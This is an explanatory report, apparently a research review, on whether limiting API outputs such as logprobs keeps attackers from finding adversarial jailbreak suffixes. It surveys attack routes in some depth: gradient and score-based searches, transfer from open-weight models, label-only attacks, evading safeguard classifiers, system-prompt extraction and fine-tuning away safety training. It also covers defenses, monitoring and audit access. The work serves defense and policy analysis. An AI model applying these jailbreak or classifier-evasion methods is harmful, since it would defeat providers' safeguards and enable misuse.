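# Whether restricted model access prevents the discovery of adversarial suffixes

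## Adversarial suffixes and the kinds of access an attacker may have

An adversarial suffix is a sequence of tokens that an attacker adds to the end of a request to make a language model comply when it would otherwise refuse. It is a kind of jailbreak, which is any input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should withhold. Attackers find suffixes by automated search, a technique that a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and colleagues made widely known. The search is easiest to describe when the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that training produced.

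Many of the most capable models run only on their providers' servers, and customers reach them through an application programming interface (API). Customers of these API-only models never see the weights, and the provider decides how much to return with each response, which may be a few probabilities, the text alone, or only a notice that a filter blocked the request. Companies that rely on these limits need to know whether an attacker can still find a working suffix. The question also matters for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a suffix that works on one model sometimes works on another.

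### How a model picks the next token

A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, and a language model reads and writes one token at a time. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The model draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

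Suppose a toy model can output only three tokens and has to continue "The cat sat on the". It gives "mat" a logit of 2, "sofa" a logit of 1 and "roof" a logit of 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Interfaces usually report the logarithms of these probabilities, or logprobs, which here are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The conversion preserves the differences between the logits but not their absolute values, so logits of 102, 101 and 100 would give exactly the same probabilities.

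Some interfaces offer top-k output, returning probabilities for only the k most likely tokens. With k set to 2, the user of the toy model sees "mat" at 0.67 and "sofa" at 0.24, but not "roof". Because the toy model has only three tokens, the user can recover the missing 0.09 by subtraction. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, so subtraction gives only the total probability of all the hidden tokens. If a change of wording doubled the probability of one hidden token, the user could not tell which one.

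Providers offer logprobs for legitimate uses. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, presented them to Google's customers as a debugging tool and a way to build more reliable applications. Withholding logprobs therefore also deprives honest developers of a useful tool.

### Refusal training and the search for a suffix

A model trained on a vast body of text can write about most of what was in it, including harmful material. Refusal training comes afterwards. In its common form, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely, including refusals of harmful requests. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) argue in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* that this only redistributes probability among things the model could already do, so the model can still write the harmful answer but is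 less likely to. They infer this from research on how models learn to reason, rather than from measurements of refusal training.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) builds on research that found current safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier finding that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's internal representations, roughly a pattern of activity that can be stronger or weaker. If refusal depends on so little, an input that disturbs the opening of the reply may be enough to undo it.

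In Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, Ben-Tov and colleagues traced how information flows from each part of the request to the last few tokens before the reply. Successful adversarial suffixes dominated that flow and largely crowded out the harmful instruction.

The typical suffix is gibberish to a human reader because the search judges candidates by their effect on the model, not by grammar or sense, and nearly all possible token sequences are gibberish. An attacker can also require the suffix to resemble ordinary text, as NIST (2025), the American standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Attackers also write jailbreaks by hand or have another language model write them. These jailbreaks read as normal prose, and their success is not in itself evidence that anyone can find a suffix.

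Nobody has a formula that yields a working suffix directly, so attackers have to search by trial and error. The number of candidates is enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of twenty tokens. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that small changes in wording can cause large and unpredictable shifts in what a model does, so a suffix that differs only slightly from a working one may have a completely different effect.

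An attacker searching for a suffix needs feedback on whether each change helped. A lock with four ten-digit dials takes at most forty tries to open if each dial clicks at the right digit, but up to ten thousand if the lock stays silent until all four are right. Token probabilities can provide feedback like the clicks. A common measure of progress is the probability that the model begins its reply by agreeing, which can rise from one in a million to one in a thousand while every reply the attacker reads is still a refusal. The lock comparison somewhat understates the difficulty, because the tokens of a suffix act together and the attacker cannot settle them one by one.

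Even with good feedback, the search takes a lot of computation. By Nasr and colleagues' figures, the 2023 paper's method needs about 256,000 evaluations of the model for one twenty-token suffix. An attacker using their own hardware pays for the computing. Through a provider's interface, each evaluation would be a separate query that the provider can charge for, log and count.

### What each level of access reveals

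NIST describes query access as varying in how much control users have over the generation and how rich the returned output is. The levels below are ordered by what users get back, with possession of the weights at the top.

| Access | What the attacker receives | In the three-token example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Every score and internal value, and the effect that a small change in the input would have on them | Logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the way each would move if the sentence changed |
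| All scores | A score for every possible next token | 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 |
| Top-k scores | Scores for the k likeliest tokens | With k at 2: 0.67 and 0.24 |
| Text only | The reply | "mat", about two times in three |
| Bare notice of a block | The fact that a filter stopped the request, sometimes with a reason | No token at all |

The top row differs from the others in giving the attacker access to gradients. The attacker can use a gradient to estimate how a slight change in the input would affect a score, and so which changes to try first. This advantage is limited because gradients describe smooth changes, while tokens can only be replaced whole. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

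The step from all scores to top-k scores is larger than it looks in the table. Researchers who study attacks often assume that the attacker can see a score for every token. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, a customer can get logprobs for at most 20 tokens at each position, up from five in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023). If the model produces a token outside the top 20, the interface returns a placeholder of −9999 instead of its logprob. An attacker who needs the exact score of an unlikely token therefore cannot read it directly from the output, and an experiment that supplied all the scores may overstate what a paying customer could do.

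Several current products return no scores. OpenAI does not support logprobs while a model is reasoning, and reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. Anthropic's compatibility layer for software written for OpenAI's interface ignores requests for logprobs, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

The text of a response still gives an attacker some information. A refusal may be flat or apologetic, or it may offer a safer alternative, and an answer may be partial. But the attacker can't tell from the text whether a refusal was nearly certain or a close call.

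A bare refusal notice gives the attacker even less information. It comes from a safeguard classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. Many providers put one in front of or behind the main model. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when its classifiers decline a request before any output, the customer receives empty content, a stop reason of "refusal" and at most a policy area, such as cyber or biological harm, with a short explanation. Some refusals fit no named area and come without either. The attacker then learns nothing about whether the main model would have complied. Classifiers can also stop an answer partway through, in which case a customer on a streaming connection has already received part of the text.

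Research papers label these levels inconsistently. Nasr and colleagues use "black-box" for both an attacker who sees a score for every token and one who sees only text. The survey *SoK* (2025) uses it only for an attacker who sees just inputs and outputs, and uses "gray-box" for one who also gets limited signals such as logprobs. Park and colleagues do the same. To avoid confusion, this report uses three plainer terms. White-box access means having the weights, and therefore the gradients and all the scores. Score access means using the model through an interface that returns some token probabilities with the text. Text-only access means using it through an interface that returns only text or a notice of refusal.

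### What counts as recovery

Recovering an adversarial suffix here means finding any token sequence that works on a given model, not necessarily the one that someone with the weights would have found. There seem to be many such sequences. With white-box access, Ben-Tov and colleagues generated 1,200 for Gemma 2 2B alone. They optimized each suffix for a single harmful request and then tried it on 741. According to an automated grader, most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. A suffix at the upper end comes close to a universal jailbreak, which works on many different harmful requests. One at the lower end is much less useful to an attacker, so a claim of recovery should specify which kind was found.

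A claim that an attack works on a model should also specify how the model was set up for the test. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test requests on which an attack gets a harmful answer according to a stated judge. Park and colleagues held the attacks fixed and changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. None of their prompts concerned safety. On Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, the success rate of an attack that relied on logprobs rose from 2% to 58%. On the newer Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of a different attack fell from 54% to as little as 2%.

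Recovery in this sense is separate from extracting the model itself or its hidden prompt, which attackers also try to do. NIST calls the first of these model extraction, and it has had only partial success so far. Researchers have used queries to work out the internal width and one layer of commercial language models, but earlier theoretical work found that reconstructing even a functional equivalent of a model is computationally prohibitive in general. The hidden prompt, which contains the developer's confidential instructions, has proved much easier to extract. NIST cites a study in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of prompts for certain models and datasets. A provider could protect both the model and the prompt perfectly and still have a model that is vulnerable to a suffix, because the attacker needs only an input that works.

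An attacker without access to the weights can still search for an adversarial suffix in three ways. First, the attacker can try to reconstruct the scores that the interface hides. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes a major line of work that computes the logprobs of closed models indirectly and uses them to generate attacks. Second, the attacker can search using only the text replies. *SoK* (2026), a later survey, describes black-box attackers who observe the model's responses, including refusals, and adapt their prompts. Third, the attacker can use transfer, which means finding a suffix on an open-weight model with white-box access and trying it on the API-only model. NIST treats open-weight models as a feasible way into closed systems for this reason. Limiting what the closed model's interface returns does not hinder the search on the open-weight model, because that search runs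 on the attacker's own machine.

Researchers disagree about how well each route works, partly over what resources an attacker may use. Nasr and colleagues grant the attacker ample computing power because they want to know whether a defense can be broken at all, and they would not count a defense as secure if a cluster of GPUs could defeat it in a day. A provider that charges for every query and can close an account has reason to ask instead how many attempts an attacker gets before someone notices.

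## The main views on whether restricted access protects a model

Researchers disagree about what a provider gains by restricting access. Some believe that each piece of information a provider withholds makes the model measurably safer, while others believe that withholding information only delays attacks. A third group trusts the filters and monitoring around the model, and a fourth thinks that the decision to release or keep the weights matters far more than any interface setting. These positions overlap, and some experiments support more than one of them.

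### Withholding information raises the cost of attack

An attacker needs fewer queries to find a suffix when each response reveals more. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) measured, in bits, how much information the visible output of one query gives an attacker about whether the attack succeeds. They derived a minimum number of queries that falls as this information increases. In their experiments, an attack took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the reply text, and about a hundred when the attacker also saw logits.

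Attackers can use a model's written reasoning as well as its token probabilities. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Kaneko and Baldwin found that attackers who could read it also needed far fewer queries. A provider that hides the token probabilities but displays the reasoning therefore still gives attackers useful information.

Kaneko and Baldwin argue that a provider can get "measurable safety margins" by combining its choice of what to disclose with a limit on queries. Suppose an attack needs a hundred queries when the provider discloses the logits and a thousand when it withholds them. If the provider closes any account that sends 500 suspicious requests, withholding the logits means the attacker loses the account before the attack succeeds. The model itself is equally easy to fool in both cases, and without a limit the attacker would pay for the thousand queries.

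The margin therefore depends on someone counting queries. It also depends on the attacker having no better source of information than querying the target, which is the only source the theory covers. An attacker who already has a working suffix may need only one query.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for software developers, gives similar advice. Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* recommends that providers restrict or obscure logprobs in API responses. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends obscuring a model's confidence because "many attacks rely on rich output information", but makes an exception for attackers who can use the same model or a similar one. That exception could cover a lot of attackers, since many capable open-weight models are available.

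Research on other kinds of machine learning also suggests that what an attacker knows matters. A 2024 survey of attacks on classifiers, one of several papers titled *SoK*, compared published attacks by what the attacker knew. The survey found that some kinds of information, particularly information about the model under attack, had a disproportionate effect on how well attacks performed. But it also noted that existing defenses don't protect adequately even against attackers with very limited capabilities.

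### Attackers adapt to whatever remains

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) concluded in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* that "adaptivity is crucial". They reported a 100% success rate both on a range of models that revealed token probabilities and on Anthropic's Claude models of the time, which did not. For the Claude models, they either reused an attack developed on another model or exploited a different feature of the interface. They argued that each model has its own weak points, some of which come from its interface, and that an attacker who loses one kind of feedback looks for another method of attack.

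One view is that withholding logprobs makes an adversarial suffix harder to find but does not remove it. A suffix that makes a model comply when its logprobs are visible works just as well when they are hidden, because the model's computation is the same. The attacker also has an easier task than the defender, because an attacker needs only one method that works, while the defender has to show that no method does.

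This view long predates machine learning. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, and security specialists still criticize systems that rely on a secret design as "security through obscurity". *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) applied Kerckhoffs' principle to machine learning, advising researchers to assume that an attacker knows exactly how a defense works, even if the attacker cannot see inside the model.

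The principle does allow some secrets. A cipher's design can be public as long as its key stays hidden. Carlini and colleagues propose two tests for an acceptable secret: the defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and nobody should be able to extract it by querying the system. Adding the same secret random numbers to every output fails the second test, because an attacker who knows what the output should have been can subtract it to recover the secret. Adding fresh random numbers for each query is acceptable.

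Hidden token probabilities do poorly on the first of these tests because a provider cannot replace them without changing the model's weights. The weights also do poorly on it, since retraining a large model after a leak is slow and expensive. Whether hidden token probabilities pass the second test depends on how much an attacker can work out through the interface, which only experiments can settle.

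The best-known precedent comes from image recognition. Tiny changes to an image, often invisible to people, could make a classifier mislabel it, and an attacker with white-box access could use gradients to find those changes. Many researchers proposed defenses that seemed to stop such attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses that were accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year and were supposed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on making the gradients useless to the attacker, for example by adding randomness or steps that have no gradient. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

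One of the six defenses resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Under the strongest attack its designers tried, the classifier labeled 32.8% of the images correctly. The designers dismissed a stronger attack that covered more of the random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found a practical way to account for the randomness and reduced the accuracy to zero.

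Carlini and colleagues conclude that hiding gradients can make an attack fail without reducing the number of inputs that fool the model. Athalye and colleagues go further and say that slowing an attacker down is not a defense. They write that "the robustness has not increased" if finding an adversarial input takes ten seconds instead of one. This view seems to contradict Kaneko and Baldwin's idea of a safety margin.

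The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the 2018 defenses were presented as secure against people who had the weights. A provider that withholds logprobs claims only to be secure against customers without the weights. Athalye and colleagues excluded from their study a paper that claimed only this narrower kind of security, and they accept that a defender may keep the weights secret and specify what a query returns. They also ran their attacks on their own machines, where no provider could count the queries.

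The precedent is still a good reason to distrust a defense that has survived only the attacks its designers tried. The same pattern has appeared in research on language models. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) cites defenses that did well on fixed sets of attacks but failed once an attacker could adapt. It tests its own defense against an attacker that reads each reply and revises the next prompt, which requires only text access to the model.

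### Filters and monitoring do most of the work

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has spent two years testing the safeguards of leading AI companies and reports that it has jailbroken every model it tested. People who share its outlook assume that a model's own refusals will sometimes fail, so they rely on protections outside the model, such as safeguard classifiers, log reviews and account bans.

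UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI, using only feedback on whether each request was blocked. UK AISI notes that most earlier automated attacks fail with so little feedback because they need scores, gradients or a written reply. This supports the case for withholding information, but the researchers developed a new attack that did not need what the providers had withheld, much as Andriushchenko and colleagues would predict.

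The restriction still made the attack difficult in other ways. UK AISI took months to develop it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The attack required more than 600,000 queries against each classifier. UK AISI ran it on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and expects that an ordinary account would probably have been closed after repeated blocks.

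UK AISI therefore recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone. If a classifier checks each request separately, an attacker can keep trying until it makes a mistake. But a long run of blocked requests from one customer is conspicuous even if the classifier eventually lets one through. The institute also advises against relying on any single layer of defense, especially one that an attacker can test directly.

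Anthropic says it runs classifiers that block requests in real time and more powerful ones that scan for jailbreaks afterwards, when speed matters less. It exempts some users from the real-time blocking, so two customers of the same model may face quite different barriers.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, makes a broader claim for safeguards in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026): "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." The group had found that the cost of jailbreaking four leading models differed by more than a hundredfold. Every weakness it found was of a known type, and other companies were already using a defense against it.

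The comparison is good evidence that safeguards vary, but it doesn't show how much protection withholding logprobs adds, because FAR.AI did not vary the interface while holding everything else constant. It also doesn't show that filters alone account for the differences, because FAR.AI also counts refusal training and monitors that read a model's reasoning as safeguards.

FAR.AI also points out that an attacker who fails with one model is likely to try another. If a comparable model, such as an open-weight one, is easy to break, a company can protect its own product well and still do little to stop attackers from getting dangerous help.

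### The release of weights matters more than any interface setting

A provider can change what its API returns at any time, but it can't take back weights that people have downloaded. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) write that "open release of model weights is irreversible". Although they don't oppose open release, they set out the facts its opponents rely on. Users can share copies after the developer objects, and can run the model on their own hardware, where the developer can't see what they ask. Limits on who may download the weights are hard to enforce, as Meta discovered when it released its first LLaMA model in 2023.

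People who have a model's weights can also change them. Research cited by Casper, Kolt and colleagues found that further training on a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo a model's safety training. This may be easier than finding an adversarial suffix, and an attacker who can do it has little need for one. Whether an attacker can find a suffix therefore matters less for an open-weight model than for an API-only model.

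The case against releasing weights is strongest where the model is highly capable and no comparable model is already available. Kapoor and colleagues cite Seger and colleagues (2023) among those who argue that widely available weights would help malicious actors. An attacker who has the weights can work privately, without triggering a provider's classifier, using up a query limit or risking a closed account. Open weights can also weaken the protection of closed models by giving attackers a model to practice on.

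The distinction between open and closed models is not absolute. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model (train it further on their own examples), which can also weaken its refusals. Many people who use open-weight models rent them from hosting companies, which could monitor their customers. A closed model gives its developer more control, but this helps only if the developer uses that control.

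Kapoor and colleagues reply that critics should measure marginal risk, the extra risk that open models create beyond the risk from closed models or older technology such as web search. An open model that repeats information from Wikipedia adds very little risk. To assess marginal risk, an analyst has to specify the threat, establish the existing risk and defenses, and show what risk the open model adds. The analyst should also consider how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state any assumptions.

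They applied this method to seven published studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Those six studies could still be correct, but on their own they did not show that open models had increased the risk to society.

The method favors openness in some cases but not others. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, since attackers had long had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake intimate images of real people, because users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, easily remove any guardrails and run the result on a laptop or phone.

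These assessments are from February 2024, and some may no longer hold. On biological weapons, for example, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies that found language models gave little more access to the relevant information than the internet did. FAR.AI wrote in July 2026 that leading models had knowledge that could help a malicious person cause mass harm, and that people had already used models to help plan terrorist attacks and develop exploits for computer systems. Kapoor and colleagues had expected marginal risk to change as models improved. Their method can take the newer evidence into account, but their 2024 conclusions are weak evidence about current models.

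They also point to the benefits of open weights. Companies can run an open-weight model on confidential data without sending the data to anyone. People other than the developer get a say in what the model should refuse, and smaller firms can build products without depending on a few large suppliers. Scientists can study the model's internal workings, and they can repeat one another's experiments, which is difficult when a provider retires a closed model. Ben-Tov and colleagues, for example, needed the weights of Gemma 2 2B to trace how suffixes work inside it.

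Kapoor and colleagues admit that their framework offers no way to weigh these benefits against the risks, so a developer cannot use it alone to decide whether to release a model. Later in 2024, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness in AI, presented marginal risk as a guide for practitioners and repeated the finding that evidence was lacking in many cases.

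The marginal-risk argument also implies that the risk added by releasing a model's weights depends on how well restricted access protects the model. Suppose a company offers a model only through an API and is deciding whether to release the weights. If attackers can already jailbreak the model easily through the API, releasing the weights adds less risk than it would if the API were secure. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are inherently safer, and cite the failures of API safeguards as one reason.

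### Restriction also hampers outside testers

A provider that withholds information from attackers usually withholds it from independent researchers too. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this makes serious outside scrutiny very difficult. An auditor with text-only access can prove that a model has a flaw by finding an input that triggers it, but can't prove that the model has none, because there are too many possible inputs to test.

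Text-only access also prevents an auditor from studying the model separately from its filters, or retraining it to see whether it has dangerous abilities that refusal training has suppressed. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows what the auditors will ask can adjust the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

Casper and colleagues accept that some of the best attacks on language models need only text access or rely on human ingenuity. But those methods tend to produce natural prose, and the researchers think an auditor who used only these methods would be very unlikely to find the gibberish adversarial suffixes that white-box searches produce.

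Greater access makes failures easier to find, which is why auditors want it and why providers hesitate to give it to the public. Casper and colleagues describe many attacks designed for restricted access as indirect or inefficient versions of white-box attacks. If they are right, restriction hinders attackers, but it equally hinders the people trying to find the failures first.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) asks for less access, treating the ability to query a model and see its outputs as the minimum for an informative audit. The paper points out that such access shows how the system behaves in practice and carries fewer risks than stronger access. It leaves open when an auditor should get more.

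A provider can at least partly avoid the dilemma by treating testers differently from customers. Casper and colleagues propose an interface that could let auditors run white-box tests on the provider's servers without being able to copy the weights. They also suggest that auditors could work at the provider's offices, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest, which are routine in financial auditing, would discourage leaks.

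Designing the special interface is still a research problem, because some internal values would let an auditor reconstruct parts of the model. But privileged access already exists in other forms. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave American and British government testers unprotected versions of its models, details of its safeguards and direct access to its classifiers' scores. Anthropic found that the scores helped the testers refine their attacks and discover vulnerabilities faster. They would presumably help criminals too, which is a good reason not to give the scores to every customer.

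Privileged access helps only the testers a company selects, so a university researcher without an agreement does not benefit. Anthropic's arrangement was voluntary, and Casper and colleagues expect developers to limit outside access unless the law requires them to grant it. Anthropic values public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, because they draw on a wider range of people than a few expert teams.

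### Where the views are compatible and where they part

A provider could act on all four views at once. It could withhold logprobs to slow attackers down, assume that some will get through anyway, monitor its traffic and keep its weights private. The choice is harder when these measures have costs. Hiding logprobs takes a useful tool away from honest customers, and keeping weights private gives up the benefits of openness, so it matters how much protection each one buys. The answer depends on six points on which the views part:

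1. How much do token probabilities help an attacker? If a search without them needs only a few more queries, a provider gains little by hiding them.
2. Can an attacker rebuild the hidden probabilities through the interface? Where this is possible, a provider that removes them from the output has made them more expensive to obtain but has not kept them secret.
3. What can an attacker achieve with text replies, or with nothing more than notices that a request was blocked? Kaneko and Baldwin expect a higher cost, while Andriushchenko and colleagues expect attackers to find another method.
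4. How often does a suffix found on an open-weight model work on an API-only model? If transfer is reliable, hidden scores and query limits protect very little.
5. Do providers notice a search early enough to stop it? UK AISI's recommendation depends on this, and so does any safety margin that a provider measures in queries.
6. What do the weights add for someone who can already attack the model through an API? They clearly allow private searches and retraining, but how much extra harm results depends on how well the API resists attack and what other models are available.

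## How much token probabilities help an attacker

Researchers measured how much probabilities help an attacker on image classifiers years before jailbreaks became a concern. A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and the attacker makes tiny changes to the picture until a wrong label has the highest one. A company that offers a classifier through an API can return every probability, a few of them, or only the top label, which is much the same choice that a language model provider has.

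### What each restriction cost attackers on image classifiers

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, attacked the same classifier using each kind of output. Each attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label without changing any pixel by more than a small amount. They used 1,000 images, or 100 when the attacker saw only the label.

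| What the attacker saw | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Hiding every probability except the top one meant that the median attack on the classifier needed about four times as many queries. Hiding the top probability too multiplied that number by another 54. If language models behave the same way, a provider that cuts its output from twenty logprobs to one gains much less protection than a provider that removes them altogether. The comparison is loose because the attack on the classifier kept its target label in first place throughout, so the attacker could always see the probability it needed. When a language model is about to refuse, the top probability belongs to a refusal, not to the response the attacker wants.

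The success rate barely fell, so restricting access protected the model almost entirely by making attacks more expensive. Clarifai, which sold image recognition through an API, then charged $2.40 per thousand queries for one of its filters. At that price the three median attacks would have cost about $28, $119 and $6,480. A provider that closed accounts after 100,000 queries would have stopped most of the label-only attacks and fewer than half of the others.

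Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial product that returned only a varying number of top labels, with "confidence scores" that were not probabilities. Google did not publish a full list of labels. They still produced a picture of skiers that the service labeled "dog" with a score of 91%, although they allowed each pixel to change by twice as much as in the main experiment.

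An attacker who sees only labels needs more queries but can get equally good results. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) compared a label-only attack with attacks that used gradients. On one standard classifier, the label-only attack found alterations about as small as those found by the gradient attacks. It ran the classifier 1.2 million times per picture, while a well-known gradient attack needed 16,000 runs and as many gradient computations. A practical attacker could have stopped far sooner, because much of that effort went into shrinking changes that people could already hardly see. The label-only attack also fooled two of Clarifai's commercial models, which recognized brands and celebrities. Clarifai returned scores, but the attack did not use them. The commercial models were harder to fool, and some of the altered pictures had slightly visible noise.

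Label-only attacks soon needed far fewer queries. According to *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark for image classifiers, the number of queries per picture fell from about a million to tens of thousands, then to thousands, and two methods had brought it below a thousand by early 2021. These attacks could produce any wrong label, which is easier than what Ilyas and colleagues attempted, so the figures are not directly comparable with theirs. But a provider that relied on attacks needing a million queries at the end of 2017 would have been wrong by a factor of a thousand about three years later. The protection a restriction gives depends on the best attack known at the time, and a provider cannot stop researchers from finding a better one.

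The ratios may not hold for language models. An attacker can change a pixel slightly and see the probabilities change smoothly, but tokens can only be replaced whole, which makes every search harder. A text reply also reveals more than an image classifier's label does, so seeing the probabilities gives an attacker less of an advantage.

### Returning distorted scores

A provider could also deliberately distort the scores it returns. Suppose an attacker's change lowers the classifier's confidence in the right label from 0.80 to 0.79. If the interface reports a rise to 0.81, the attacker discards a useful change. The label with the highest score is still correct, so customers who need only the label are unaffected.

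Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, tested the leading defense of this type. They started with 1,000 pictures that a classifier labeled correctly and allowed the attacker 2,500 queries for each. After the attack, the classifier labeled 3.1% of them correctly without a defense and 79.9% with the first version of the defense. When they adapted the attack to the distortion, accuracy with that version fell to 17.5%. Accuracy with a second version, which its designers intended to withstand such an attacker, fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.

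Fu and colleagues proposed a more irregular distortion, meant to keep attackers from knowing whether a reported improvement is real. With this defense, the same classifier kept about 66% accuracy under the most effective of the four attacks they tried. They also proved, under certain assumptions, that an attacker who searches in the ordinary way is very unlikely to succeed even with unlimited queries. Their evidence on attackers who adapt to the defense comes mainly from their own experiments, and the earlier defense had also looked strong until someone else attacked it.

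*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) went further and chose the distortion to make the returned scores steer an attacker in the wrong direction. With a limit of 1,000 queries, the method cut one attack's success rate on a small classifier from 88% to 4%, but another's only from 80% to 39%. On a larger model, adaptive attacks, which tried to allow for the distortion, succeeded on up to 30% of pictures. An ordinary attack reached 34% on that model, so the adaptive attacks were probably not the strongest possible.

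This protection makes the service worse for honest customers. Javeri and colleagues' method moved an average of about 29 percentage points of probability from some labels to others, so customers would get a poor measure of the classifier's confidence. Each query would also take about 15% more computing time.

Fu and colleagues point out that distorting scores also does nothing against an attacker who ignores them. Brendel and colleagues had found a similar weakness in an older defense that made gradients useless. The defense cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but their label-only attack still found alterations about the same size as those it found on an undefended model. Distortion therefore makes sense only while label-only attacks take much more effort than attacks that use scores.

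Both 2026 studies tested only image classifiers, but OpenAI's language models have had a mild form of distortion by accident. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, using every setting that should make the output repeatable, but the logprobs still varied. The probability of the most likely first token ranged from roughly 52% to 58%, so an attacker looking for a one-percentage-point improvement could easily mistake noise for progress. The researchers report that the noise made their search less effective, although it still succeeded "to a large extent".

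### Kaneko and Baldwin's experiment on language models

Kaneko and Baldwin tried to measure directly how much scores help an attacker, using seven language models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. The attacks aimed to extract a hidden system prompt, jailbreak the model, or recover an article that further training had made the model forget. The attacker saw the reply alone, the reply with logits, the reply with the model's written reasoning, or all three. Each attack stopped after 2,000 queries.

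Their abstract gives a thousand queries with the reply alone, a hundred with logits, and a few dozen with the full reasoning. In their conclusion, the median jailbreak falls from "thousands" of queries to "tens", but "thousands" is hard to reconcile with the cap of 2,000 queries per attack. Elsewhere they write that revealing both logits and reasoning cuts the number of queries roughly tenfold. The size of the reduction is therefore uncertain, but it is large in all three accounts.

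Access to logits helped only the attacks that adapted to each response. One of the three methods simply paraphrased the request until something worked, and it needed as many queries with logits as without. For the other two, which did adapt, the number of queries needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated information per query. Less random replies also revealed less information, so a provider can slow these adaptive attacks by making the model's token choices less random as well as by hiding logits.

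The experiment gives a provider limited evidence, because only one of the two adaptive methods searched for a suffix and the headline figures also cover other kinds of attack. The suffix search needs scores, so where the interface returned none, Kaneko and Baldwin had it estimate them from sampled replies. An attack designed to use the text directly might have needed far fewer queries, in which case the measured gap overstates how much logits help an attacker.

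They also defined success generously. A jailbreak counted if OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the reply as harmful in any category, even if the reply would not have helped anyone do harm.

Only one of the paper's seven models is closed. That model is GPT-4o mini, which the paper labels "GPT-4" although it is smaller and cheaper than GPT-4. The paper also describes DeepSeek-R1 as closed, but DeepSeek published its weights in January 2025. An attacker could download the weights of the other six models and see every score, so the provider's choice of what to output would protect very little.

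### The bound on the number of queries

Kaneko and Baldwin's formula for the minimum number of queries is:

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

Here N is the number of queries, ε is the chance of error that the attacker will tolerate, and I is the mutual information, in bits, between what one query reveals and the property the attacker wants to learn. The answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit if both answers were equally likely, and much less if the attacker could almost have predicted it.

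An attacker who tolerates a 1% chance of error has to collect log₂(1/0.01) = 6.64 bits. That takes 664 queries at 0.01 bit per query and about 13 at 0.5 bit. According to *How many queries does it take to break an AI?*, an article from the researchers' university, MBZUAI, the formula can "predict the minimum number of queries an adversary needs". A provider might well use such a number to set its query limits, so it matters whether the formula is correct.

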